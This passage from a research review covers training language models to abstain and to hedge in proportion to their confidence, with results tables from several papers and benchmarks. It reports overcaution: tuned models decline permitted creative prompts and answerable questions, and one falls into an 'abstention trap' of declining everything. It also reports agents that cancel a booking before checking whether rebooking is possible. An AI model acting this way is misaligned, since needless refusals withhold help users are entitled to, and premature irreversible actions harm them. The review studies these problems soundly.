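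The experiment also can't distinguish a learned habit of answering from interference by new facts, because every unknown claim is also a new fact. It used one small model and one dataset, and it didn't test shares of known claims between 50% and 100%. The original Open Assistant answers fall in that gap, at 79% by the same test. In a separate comparison with 100 abstention examples, two looser versions of the recall test reduced abstentions on biographies from 66 to 34 and 38, but a stricter version also reduced them, to 40. Small changes in the share of known claims therefore don't have a consistent effect.

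### Unanswerable questions and other tasks

Becker and colleagues also tested the models on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. The last column is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstained, calculated from precision and recall. Each cell gives the result for the model trained on the original answers first and for the Recall Rewrite model second.

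| Unanswerable questions | Precision | Recall | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a false premise | 83.1% / 74.0% | 56.6% / 64.1% | 12% / 23% |
| About invented concepts | 79.0% / 71.4% | 43.9% / 66.3% | 12% / 27% |
| Real questions with invented words swapped in | 67.7% / 62.6% | 50.7% / 79.1% | 24% / 47% |

Recall Rewrite identified more unanswerable questions in every set, but also roughly doubled the share of answerable questions that the model declined. The 4-billion-parameter model may not have known the answers to some of those questions.

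Becker and colleagues emphasize that Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, in all three sets (68.7, 68.8 and 69.9). But a model that abstained on every question would score 66.7, so these scores are weak evidence of good judgement. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions about whether to answer, is more informative. It rose from 66.1% to 69.9% on invented concepts and from 63.3% to 65.9% on swapped words, but fell from 72.6% to 70.8% on false premises.

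On four tests of general ability, the average fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. The largest drop, from 57.5% to 54.3%, was on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format. The Recall Rewrite model declined 30 of IFEval's 541 prompts, saying it had insufficient information. Most of these were creative tasks, such as writing a joke about a tax official. On the prompts where it didn't say it lacked information, the two models did about equally well.

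The model probably learned this from faulty abstentions in its training data, which included one for the prompt "Tell me a funny joke!" In seven cases, the rewriter abstained even though the recall test had removed no claims. One of the seven prompts was a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food today can have eaten pizza. Code also appeared in 31% of the answers that became abstentions but only 14% of the others. The rewriter made these errors because it judged that too little information was left, so a developer could prevent some of them by forbidding abstention when the test has removed no claims.

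### Comparison with later training stages

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with OLMo 3 7B's official checkpoints after SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. They also trained the OLMo base model on the Open Assistant data, with and without Recall Rewrite.

| Model | Abstentions, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
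|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% | 77.9% |
| Official, after preference training | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% | 78.5% |
| SFT on original Open Assistant answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37.3% | 77.9% |
| SFT with Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47.3% | 82.7% |

The official checkpoints rarely abstained before preference training, which raised the number of biographies with abstentions from 9 to 200. Supported claims also increased, because the model wrote much more about the people it did describe. Recall Rewrite produced fewer abstentions and lost about 1,600 supported claims. It did better than every official checkpoint on WildHalu but worse than the final one on biographies.

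Qwen's official 4-billion-parameter assistant abstained on 243 biographies, about as often as the Recall Rewrite model, but made 6,100 supported claims to that model's 2,561. So a model that abstains often can still give detailed answers. The official models had both far more training data and the extra training stages, so these comparisons can't show which made the difference. Becker and colleagues did not put a Recall Rewrite model through preference training or reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether the benefits would add up.

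## Training hedges that match the model's confidence

When Becker and colleagues limited training answers to a model's knowledge, they cut the claim that Warsaw became a capital in 1596, although nine of the model's ten answers gave the right year. A hedge such as "Warsaw very likely became the capital in 1596" would have told the reader how far to trust the date, which is more useful than leaving it out and safer than stating it flatly.

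### From calibration to faithful hedging

Researchers were training models to hedge before ChatGPT appeared. In 2022, Sabrina Mielke and colleagues trained a separate predictor to estimate whether a chatbot's answer was right, and used the estimate to choose a hedge. The same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans taught GPT-3 to add a label such as "high confidence" to show how likely its answer was to be right. In *Linguistic calibration of long-form generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues extended the idea to answers with many claims. They had a language model summarize several sampled answers into one hedged text, trained a model on such texts, and then used reinforcement learning to make its hedges more accurate.

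As Eikema and colleagues point out, all this work aims at calibration, so developers need to know which answers are right. Their own method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), aims at faithful hedging and needs no answer key. It works as follows:

1. Sample ten responses to a question from the model's full distribution, without favouring its likeliest words.
2. Split each response into its assertions. (In the experiments they skipped this step, because at least 98% of the short answers contained only one.)
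3. Compute the confidence in each assertion as the share of the other nine responses that do not contradict it.
4. Look up the phrase for that confidence.
5. Attach the phrase. Either a second language model works it into the sentence, or a template adds a short sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
6. Fine-tune the model on the hedged responses with the usual SFT loss.

The table shows how often OLMo2 13B, after training, used each phrase in its answers to 932 questions from PopQA, a difficult dataset of factual questions.

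| Confidence | Phrase | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | Impossible | 33.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | Almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | Unlikely | 3.0% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | Possible | 7.2% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | Likely | 6.4% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | Quite likely | 3.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | Very likely | 7.5% |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | Certain | 1.8% |

Suppose that seven of ten samples name Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else*, and the other three each give a different name. Each Allen response matches six of the other nine, so its confidence is 6/9, or 0.67, which corresponds to "likely". The count excludes the response itself, which always matches and would raise the figure to 0.70. The three remaining responses match no others, so their confidence is zero. The training data then contain "It is likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything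 Else*" seven times, and one sentence beginning "It is impossible that" for each of the other three names.

### Why the answers should stay the same

Training on "impossible" answers looks wasteful, but it keeps the model's beliefs where they were. Let *Y* be a response sampled from the model to the question *x*, *f*(*Y*) its hedged version, and *n* a function that returns the answer a response names, ignoring any hedge. Hedging never changes the name, so *n*(*f*(*Y*)) = *n*(*Y*), and for every answer *a*

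$$P(n(f(Y)) = a \mid x) = P(n(Y) = a \mid x)$$

A model that fits the training data perfectly would therefore still name Allen 70% of the time, but it would now add "likely". If the researchers had kept only the responses naming Allen, training would have pushed the probability of that answer towards 100%, and "likely" would no longer have matched the model's confidence.

The argument assumes that the rewriting model never alters a claim and that the training data preserve the model's frequencies. But Eikema and colleagues balanced the data across ten confidence levels. If this removed some of the responses naming Allen and kept those with rarer names, the match would be only approximate.

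Training changed the answers little. The researchers sampled OLMo2 13B 20 times per question before and after training, and the two sets of answers differed only slightly more than two sets from the original model. Accuracy on three question sets fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. However, they counted any answer containing the correct name as right, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*" would have counted.

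### Results on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2

To score faithfulness, the researchers sorted answers into ten bands by the model's confidence, averaged the faithfulness score *F* within each band, and then averaged the ten results. A perfectly faithful model scores 1, while a model that never hedges scores about 0.5 because its score in each band equals its confidence there.

| Model and training | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
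|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, instructed to hedge | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, phrase added at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, phrase worked into the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Working the phrase into the sentence helped all three models, but adding it at the end helped Tülu 3 no more than instructing it to hedge. OLMo2 13B scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question sets it had not been trained on. Its largest score drops on individual questions were on those where it was confident and an unhedged answer would have been faithful.

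A high score doesn't guarantee a useful answer. After training, OLMo2 13B called its own answer impossible or almost impossible on 54% of the PopQA questions. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that the director was unlikely to be Bryan Elsley. That may be faithful to the model's confidence, but it only tells the reader who probably didn't direct the film. "I don't know" would be clearer. Developers could replace the lowest-confidence phrases with abstention and keep hedges for answers with real support.

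All three models had been through SFT but not preference training. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested scored hedged answers much lower than unhedged ones, so later preference training could remove what FUT had taught, though the FUT experiments did not test this.

### Hedging an answer the model did not give

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used more varied hedges. They sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-8B and used the agreement among the answers to assign each question one of five confidence levels. They paired each question with 40 sentences at its level, written by GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a question about how old Ken Noda was when the Reagans invited him to perform at the White House, one low-confidence sentence gives 20 as a "best guess".

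Unlike FUT, this method attaches the hedge to the correct answer, which may not be the one the model gave. If Qwen3-8B had said 25 in all ten samples, that agreement would have called for a confident sentence, and the training example would have stated without a hedge that Noda was 20. The model would then learn to state a fact it doesn't know with the confidence it had in a different answer.

The table compares the method with instructing the model to hedge. Tao and colleagues converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score and compared that score with whether the answer was correct. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

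| Qwen3-8B | Calibration error, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | Calibration error, NQ-Open | AUROC, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Instructed to hedge | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.73 |

Fine-tuning helped considerably on NQ-Open. On SimpleQA, the source of the training questions, it did worse than the instruction, and the model remained extremely overconfident. These figures measure calibration, so they can't show whether the hedges became more faithful. The researchers also didn't train a copy on hedged versions of the model's own answers, which would have shown how much the choice of answer matters.

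### Students copy the confidence they are given

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, varied only the stated confidence in the training examples. They sampled reasoning and answers from Qwen3-14B, replaced the percentages it had stated, and trained the base version of the same model on the edited examples. Qwen3-14B had answered York, with 85% confidence, when asked which UK city was the first European City of Culture. The training example kept this wrong answer (the correct one is Glasgow) and changed 85% to 66%.

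The new figure was a probe's estimate of the chance that the answer was right, based on the model's activations just before the answer. Another student learned from the share of samples that gave the same answer, and a third learned from the percentage the original model had stated. The table groups 1,000 TriviaQA questions into tenths by the original model's stated confidence.

| Questions | Original, accuracy | Original, stated | Student trained on stated figures | Student trained on agreement | Student trained on probe |
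|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 14.1% | 67.5% | 75.6% | 37.4% | 29.5% |
| Fourth tenth | 54.6% | 90.7% | 90.6% | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Seventh tenth | 94.0% | 95.9% | 95.0% | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| Highest tenth | 98.9% | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The student trained on the original model's figures reproduced that model's overconfidence almost exactly, and exceeded it on the hardest questions. This experiment is close to the missing one on assertive and hedged demonstrations, though it varies numbers instead of wording.

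The student does not always learn to copy the agreement figures, however. On 134 questions, agreement was far below the probe's estimate. The original model answered 77% of these questions correctly, but agreement averaged only about 38%. A model that is right so often must repeat the right answer more often than that, so the grouping step had probably counted different wordings of one answer as different answers. Xi and colleagues say the student inherited this error, but they measured its confidence on these questions at 4 points above its accuracy. Inheriting the error would have put its confidence about 38 points below. This suggests that the agreement figures were too noisy there for the student to learn.

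A more accurate target doesn't always produce a better student either. Another student was trained on the share of the model's sampled answers that were right, which estimates the chance of success on a training question more closely than the probe does. On three other question sets, its calibration error was 0.227, compared with 0.113 for the student trained on the probe's estimates and 0.542 for the original model. This is probably because the probe uses only information in the model's activations, which the student can learn to use on new questions. The measured success rate also varies for reasons that the activations don't reflect, and the student can only memorize that variation question by question. If so, confidence targets should come from the model's own state, for the same reason that "I don't know" labels should.

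### What readers take a hedge to mean

Mapping 0.67 to "likely" assumes that readers will turn "likely" back into something near 0.67. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, treat the meaning of a hedged sentence as a spread of values and describe it with a Beta distribution:

$$S = \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad \mu = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \kappa = \alpha + \beta$$

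The mean μ is the confidence that readers perceive on average, and the concentration κ is high when they agree. Two phrases could both have a mean of 0.67 but differ in κ. If one has κ = 90, its standard deviation is 0.05 and most readers understand something between 0.62 and 0.72. If the other has κ = 9, its standard deviation is 0.15 and the range is about 0.52 to 0.82. The two phrases would be equivalent in FUT's table. Yeh and colleagues choose hedges by both mean and spread, but their values come from asking language models to rate sentences, which at best approximates how human readers would interpret them.

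Tao and colleagues had crowdworkers rate how confident 10,000 sentences sounded, with five ratings per sentence. The researchers kept a rating only if it lay within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers had given for sentences of that level. Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, about a quarter, met this test. If all the workers had rated like the careful ones, about two-thirds would be expected to meet it. Some of the rejected ratings reflect inattention, since some workers gave 100 to sentences that declined to answer, against their instructions. But the researchers also accept that readers could reasonably interpret "I believe the answer is apple" as either 30% or 70% confident.

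A model can hedge faithfully by the average reader's standard and still mislead many individual readers. A stated percentage avoids this problem. Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo2 13B to predict a number instead of a phrase, and it scored 0.81 for faithfulness on PopQA, slightly above the 0.78 for phrases. A developer could also keep the number internal and translate it into phrases suited to a particular user.

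### Whether one phrase keeps one meaning

If a model used hedges consistently, users could learn what they mean, even if the model used them differently from people. For example, it might write "perhaps" when it is 80% confident. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests 13 models on 11 datasets for this consistency. The researchers measured a model's confidence by how much its samples agreed. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence over the sentences in which it used the phrase, then checked how far this average was from its confidence when it used the same phrase in other sentences.

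The table shows five of the models. The rank correlation is 1 if a model orders its phrases from least to most confident in the same way on every dataset, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Rank correlation, with unhedged sentences | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
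| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

An error of 0.22 is large, because each of FUT's phrases covers a range only 0.10 to 0.15 wide. For four of the five models, much of the apparent consistency also comes from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. These models are more confident when they don't hedge, but the difference in confidence between "probably" and "possibly" is not very consistent across datasets.

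These models were only told to hedge when uncertain, and none had been trained on a fixed set of phrases. FUT may well do better, since its faithfulness barely changed across three question sets. But all three consist of short factual questions, while the 11 datasets vary in subject, format and difficulty. Only running the same test on a FUT model would show whether its "likely" means the same in a medical answer as in film trivia.

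### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

FUT measures confidence by agreement, which helps readers only to the extent that agreement predicts whether an answer is true. On average it does. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, phrased each fact in five ways and had models choose from a fixed list of answers. They combined the agreement between phrasings with the probability of the answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, this combined score had a calibration error of 0.034, compared with 0.114 for the probability from one phrasing. When the phrasings disagreed, however, the researchers used the answer with the lowest probability, so the two scores don't always apply to the same answer.

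Agreement alone had a Brier score of 0.153, about the same as the single probability (0.155) and worse than the combination (0.095), since lower scores are better. FUT uses agreement alone, but it compares freely sampled answers to one question, while Kissling and colleagues compared answers to rewordings of a question.

Averages also hide wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. On questions where the model's most frequent answer was the same wrong one in every order, the original model stated an average confidence of 89%, and the probe's estimate was 67%. The students trained on better targets also remained confident.

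The gap between a hedge and the truth has two parts. For any group of answers, let *D* be the average certainty of the wording, *C* the average agreement between samples and *A* the share that are right. Then

$$D - A = (D - C) + (C - A)$$

FUT reduces the first part by matching the wording to the agreement between samples. It leaves the second part alone because it is designed to avoid changing the model's underlying confidence. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all ten samples for each of 100 questions, and 80 of the answers are right. FUT trains it to write "It is certain" every time, which is faithful to the agreement between samples but overstates the model's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

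With an answer key, a developer could choose phrases by measured accuracy instead. All 100 answers would then say "quite likely", which is calibrated. But the correction may fail on other questions. When Xi and colleagues rescaled the original model's stated confidence to fit its accuracy on TriviaQA, calibration error there fell from 0.178 to 0.013. On three other question sets, the error after the same rescaling was 0.274.

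## Whether learned abstention holds up on new questions

A model trained to abstain could have learned to write "I don't know" either when its own information about a question is weak or when a prompt resembles the training prompts that had this answer. Both rules can work well on new questions from the collection used for training, and most of the tests described so far used such questions. The rules lead to different answers when something else about the prompt changes.

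| Change | If abstention depends on the model's knowledge | If it depends on resemblance to training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| New topic | More abstention where the model knows less | Abstention unrelated to what the model knows |
| New wording or format, same fact | Same decision | Decision changes |
| No instruction to abstain | Little change | Abstention stops |

A mixture is also possible. Ferrando and colleagues found that base models have a signal for unfamiliar names, so training might connect "I don't know" to that signal for only some kinds of prompt.

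### Forcing an answer to the declined questions

An abstention rate means little by itself, because a model can reach 100% by declining everything. A fair test also measures the share of questions the model answers and its accuracy on those. Two models with the same results on these measures can still differ greatly. Suppose each answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 45 right and declines the other 40. A researcher then repeats the 40 declined questions and tells the models they must answer.

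| | Right when the model chose to answer | Right when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 of 60 | 5 of 40 |
| Model B | 45 of 60 | 30 of 40 |

Model A declined questions that it would mostly have got wrong. Model B would have got 75% of its 40 declined questions right, the same rate as on the questions it answered, so its choice of which to decline was no better than random.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, turn this two-pass test into a score called the Refusal Index. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of abstaining on a question and its probability of getting that question wrong. A single run doesn't reveal either probability, only whether the model abstained and whether its answer, forced if necessary, was wrong. The researchers therefore treat each outcome as a hidden, normally distributed quantity crossing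 a threshold. They find the correlation ρ between the two hidden quantities that best fits the observed counts, and convert it:

$$\text{Refusal Index} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2}\right)$$

Model A scores about 0.82 and Model B scores zero.

Pan and colleagues gave five models four system prompts encouraging different degrees of caution. Across the prompts, the standard deviation averaged 39% of the mean for the abstention rate and 9% for the index. Telling a model to be careful therefore changes how often it abstains much more than which questions it abstains on. The index was also only weakly related to accuracy across 16 models. However, the index requires a known right answer to every question, and the second prompt may affect what the model recalls.

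### Removing the instruction

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (December 2025) trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the question was unanswerable. When they removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model abstained on none of the unanswerable questions.

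The model had seen plenty of prompts without the instruction, so it may have learned to abstain only when the instruction is present. The result would be less surprising if training never rewarded abstention without the instruction, but the short description of the test leaves this open. The paper mentions only reinforcement learning here, so this is not direct evidence about demonstrations. But SFT on data with the same pattern should teach the same behavior, since the loss is lowest when the model reproduces that pattern. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt.

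A prompt can also produce much of what looks like the effect of training. *DeclineCraft* tests this with 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models get passages from the March 2025 version of the game's wiki. These passages and the models' own knowledge should be enough to answer 700 of the questions, while the other 300 are about features added to the wiki later. The table compares small models tuned to abstain with the model they started from and with the larger Gemma 4 31B, which had no special tuning to abstain. The last column averages the two before it, so a model that always answers or always abstains would score 50%.

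| Model | Unanswerable questions, correct abstentions | Answerable questions attempted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 98% | 67% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | 76% |
| Abstain-R1 3B with its own prompt | 87.7% | 73.1% | 80% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 95.7% | 90% |

Preference training raised Trust-Align's correct abstentions by 54 percentage points but did not improve its average. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted barely rose, from 50.3% for the original model to 52.2%. The original model was right on about 57% of the questions that Trust-Align attempted and 43% of those it declined, so Trust-Align was only slightly better than random at choosing which questions to answer.

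Abstain-R1's abstention rate was 52 points above the original model's, but 40 of those points came from the prompt alone. Training improved the model by adding the other 12 points while reducing attempted questions by about 3 points. *DeclineCraft* concludes that tuning moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering, not beyond it. That is true of the best combinations any tested model achieved, but Abstain-R1 started well below them and ended close to them.

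### New wording and added documents

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested how a question's wording affects abstention, using more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner". Six ordinary assistants with 7 to 12 billion parameters failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether such a thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The models' knowledge is the same in both cases, but the second question presupposes that the thing exists.

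These assistants had not been specially tuned to abstain, so the result shows how fragile abstention is without such tuning, but not whether tuning would make it more reliable. Failure rates varied more between models than between wordings, ranging overall from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that abstained more on invented things also tended to abstain more on real ones.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models given only irrelevant documents often declined questions they could answer without them. R-Tuning, which labels questions by what the model can answer, made this over-abstention worse. Training on examples with both helpful and irrelevant documents reduced it. In those examples, the answer was "I don't know" only if neither the model nor the documents had the information, so the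 model was trained to answer from its own knowledge when the documents were useless.

### New topics and a new format

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more broadly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in several ways on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions (NQ), then evaluated it on three other collections: TriviaQA (easier general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions). Each table cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

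| Training | NQ | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, instructed to abstain if unsure | 39 / 6 / 55 | 72 / 1 / 27 | 56 / 0 / 44 | 82 / 0 / 18 |
| SFT on answers only | 40 / 0 / 60 | 70 / 0 / 30 | 53 / 0 / 47 | 78 / 0 / 22 |
| R-Tuning, with "I don't know" labels | 25 / 57 / 18 | 55 / 36 / 9 | 28 / 66 / 7 | 10 / 88 / 2 |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed rewards | 35 / 54 / 12 | 61 / 32 / 6 | 39 / 57 / 4 | 72 / 18 / 10 |
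| KARL | 43 / 41 / 17 | 68 / 24 / 9 | 58 / 33 / 10 | 80 / 9 / 11 |

Abstention learned from demonstrations carried over to new topics. After R-Tuning, the model was right on 81% of the biomedical questions it answered, compared with 56% for the original model. Declining questions at random would have left this figure near 56%. The tuned model also abstained less on TriviaQA, where it could answer more of the questions, than on NQ. However, it answered only half as many biomedical questions correctly as the original model.

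Changing the format did much more damage. On ARC-Challenge, the R-Tuned model declined 88% of the questions, although the original model got 82% of them right. It was right on 84% of the few it answered, so its abstentions had almost nothing to do with difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B did less badly, declining 45% and getting 96% of the rest right, compared with 89% before training. R-Tuning's original experiments also gave mixed results on unseen subjects.

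Wang and colleagues report that caution learned on short questions carried over to long answers. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of requests for biographies, and the share of true claims rose from 29% to 76% in one version of the training. But the training also included long answers, which earned the main reward only if every claim had support. That rule would encourage a model to claim less even if nothing carried over from the short questions.

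The gains from special training also tend to shrink on unfamiliar tests. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 9.4% to 68.1% on a test built from the same sources as their demonstrations. On two tests that played no part in training, it rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and from 82.3% to 91.4%. Abstention was already high on the second test, which limited the possible gain, but the first had plenty of room for improvement.

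### Reasoning models and agents

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. They tested 20 models and found that larger ones were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, which this training emphasizes. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention but did not solve the problem.

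*DeclineCraft* offers a more controlled comparison because it runs the same weights with reasoning switched on and off. Without retrieved documents, reasoning reduced correct abstentions by 14 percentage points on average across 13 models. More than half of the lost abstentions became denials that the thing in the question existed. Asked about copper horse armor, a recent addition to Minecraft, Qwen3 32B answered, with reasoning on, that the game had no such item and that the item would provide zero armor points. *DeclineCraft* doesn't count such denials as abstentions, and counting them changes its finding about reasoning. With retrieved documents, reasoning made no consistent difference.

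On the same benchmark, correct abstention had no significant link to release date across 27 models, most of them from 2025, or to size across the 20 with downloadable weights. When given documents, Gemma 4 31B abstained on 83% of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen3.5 27B abstained on only 36%, or 16% with reasoning switched on. Both attempted nearly all the answerable questions. A developer's training choices therefore seem to matter more than general ability.

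Deciding when to abstain is harder for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, because they can do damage before they abstain. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and stop or ask for clarification in the other. A model gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so a model that always acts or always declines scores zero.

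The 17 models tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. Newer models may do better. Some agents cancelled a flight before checking whether they could rebook it, then told the user that the rebooking had failed. The tasks also cover ambiguity, conflicting instructions and broken tools, so a low score may not mean that a model misjudges its own knowledge.

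### Why a score for right answers ends abstention

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as an error. Even a guess that is probably wrong then has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who select or train models by these scores will favour guessing.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's chance of being right is above *t*. The 3-point penalty in the example of Goldberg's rewards corresponds to a threshold of 75%.

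Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with a reward of 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scored the same as an error. Abstention fell to zero early in training and stayed there on all four question sets. The model also answered more questions correctly, getting 56% of NQ questions right compared with 40% after answer-only SFT.

### Does reinforcement learning find the boundary better?

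Penalizing errors can lead a model to abstain too often. Gao and colleagues gave models 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, and found that they could fall into an "abstention trap". The training method samples a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, so the method reinforces the abstentions. In one run, the model soon declined every question. All its responses then earned the same reward, so it had nothing left to learn from.

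KARL changes the rewards according to whether the model seems to know the answer:

| Responses in the group | Right answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | – | +1 | −1 |

This is knowledge probing repeated throughout training, so the implied labels change as the model improves. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the data use the simpler reward, given only for right answers, which helps the model learn to answer before it becomes cautious. The second stage uses KARL's rewards for all of the data.

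In the comparison on four question sets, both kinds of reinforcement learning gave more right answers than R-Tuning. KARL also avoided R-Tuning's collapse on multiple-choice questions. This is considerable evidence for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't isolate the ability to recognize gaps in knowledge. Rewards for right answers also improved accuracy, so a model could score higher without getting better at recognizing those gaps. The comparison didn't include a second pass in which the models had to answer every question, which would separate the two effects.

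KARL also has a more lenient threshold than the fixed rewards. With the fixed rewards, answering pays if the chance of being right is above 50%. Under KARL's rule, suppose that a group has eight responses and the other seven all attempt an answer. Abstaining earns +1 only if those seven are all wrong, so it pays when

$$(1-p)^7 > p$$

which holds for *p* below about 0.20. This helps explain why KARL answered more NQ questions than the model with fixed rewards, and also why it made more errors (17% compared with 12%). R-Tuning, for its part, used labels made before training. Relabelling its examples as the model changed might close part of the gap without any reinforcement learning, but the comparison doesn't include such a version.

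Liang and colleagues compared demonstrations and reinforcement learning more directly. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 demonstrations written by DeepSeek-V3, then used reinforcement learning on mathematical questions, about 30% of them unanswerable. The model lost a point for declining an answerable question. On an unanswerable one, it earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. The average in the table gives equal weight to declining unanswerable questions and attempting answerable ones.

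| Training | Unanswerable, declined | With the right explanation | Answerable, declined | Average | Answerable, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 45% | 48.8% |
| None, five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 68% | 50.4% |
| SFT | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 67% | 55.4% |
| SFT with many more demonstrations | 78.4% | 63.6% | 24.1% | 77% | 47.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 76% | 53.3% |
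| SFT, then reinforcement learning (Abstain-R1) | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 74% | 57.2% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning gives the best trade-off, and Abstain-R1 answers the most questions correctly among these versions. But the model trained on the larger set of demonstrations, which also covered the questions used for reinforcement learning, made slightly better decisions about when to abstain, though it was less accurate on answerable questions. Changing the penalty for needless abstention also mostly traded one kind of error for the other. With no penalty, Abstain-R1 declined 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones. Averaged over the two types of question, it correctly chose whether to answer 73% of the time, almost the same as with the full penalty.

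No one can answer these questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about gaps in one model's knowledge. KARL addresses such gaps, but Abstain-R1 compares reinforcement learning with demonstrations more fairly. Neither paper shows that reinforcement learning itself makes a model better at judging which questions it can answer.

### What demonstrations still contribute

Kang and colleagues first used SFT to get their model to abstain, so that reinforcement learning would have abstentions to reward. KARL skips SFT and relies on an instruction, which made the original Llama model abstain on 6% of NQ questions. Demonstrations can also teach a model what to say after "I don't know". Without SFT, Liang and colleagues' model learned to decline most unanswerable questions but explained what was missing in only 8.5% of cases, compared with 55.1% when SFT came first.

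A model needs little teaching to say "I don't know." Five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised abstention from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training. The original model could evidently already recognize many unanswerable questions, and the examples showed it how to respond to them.

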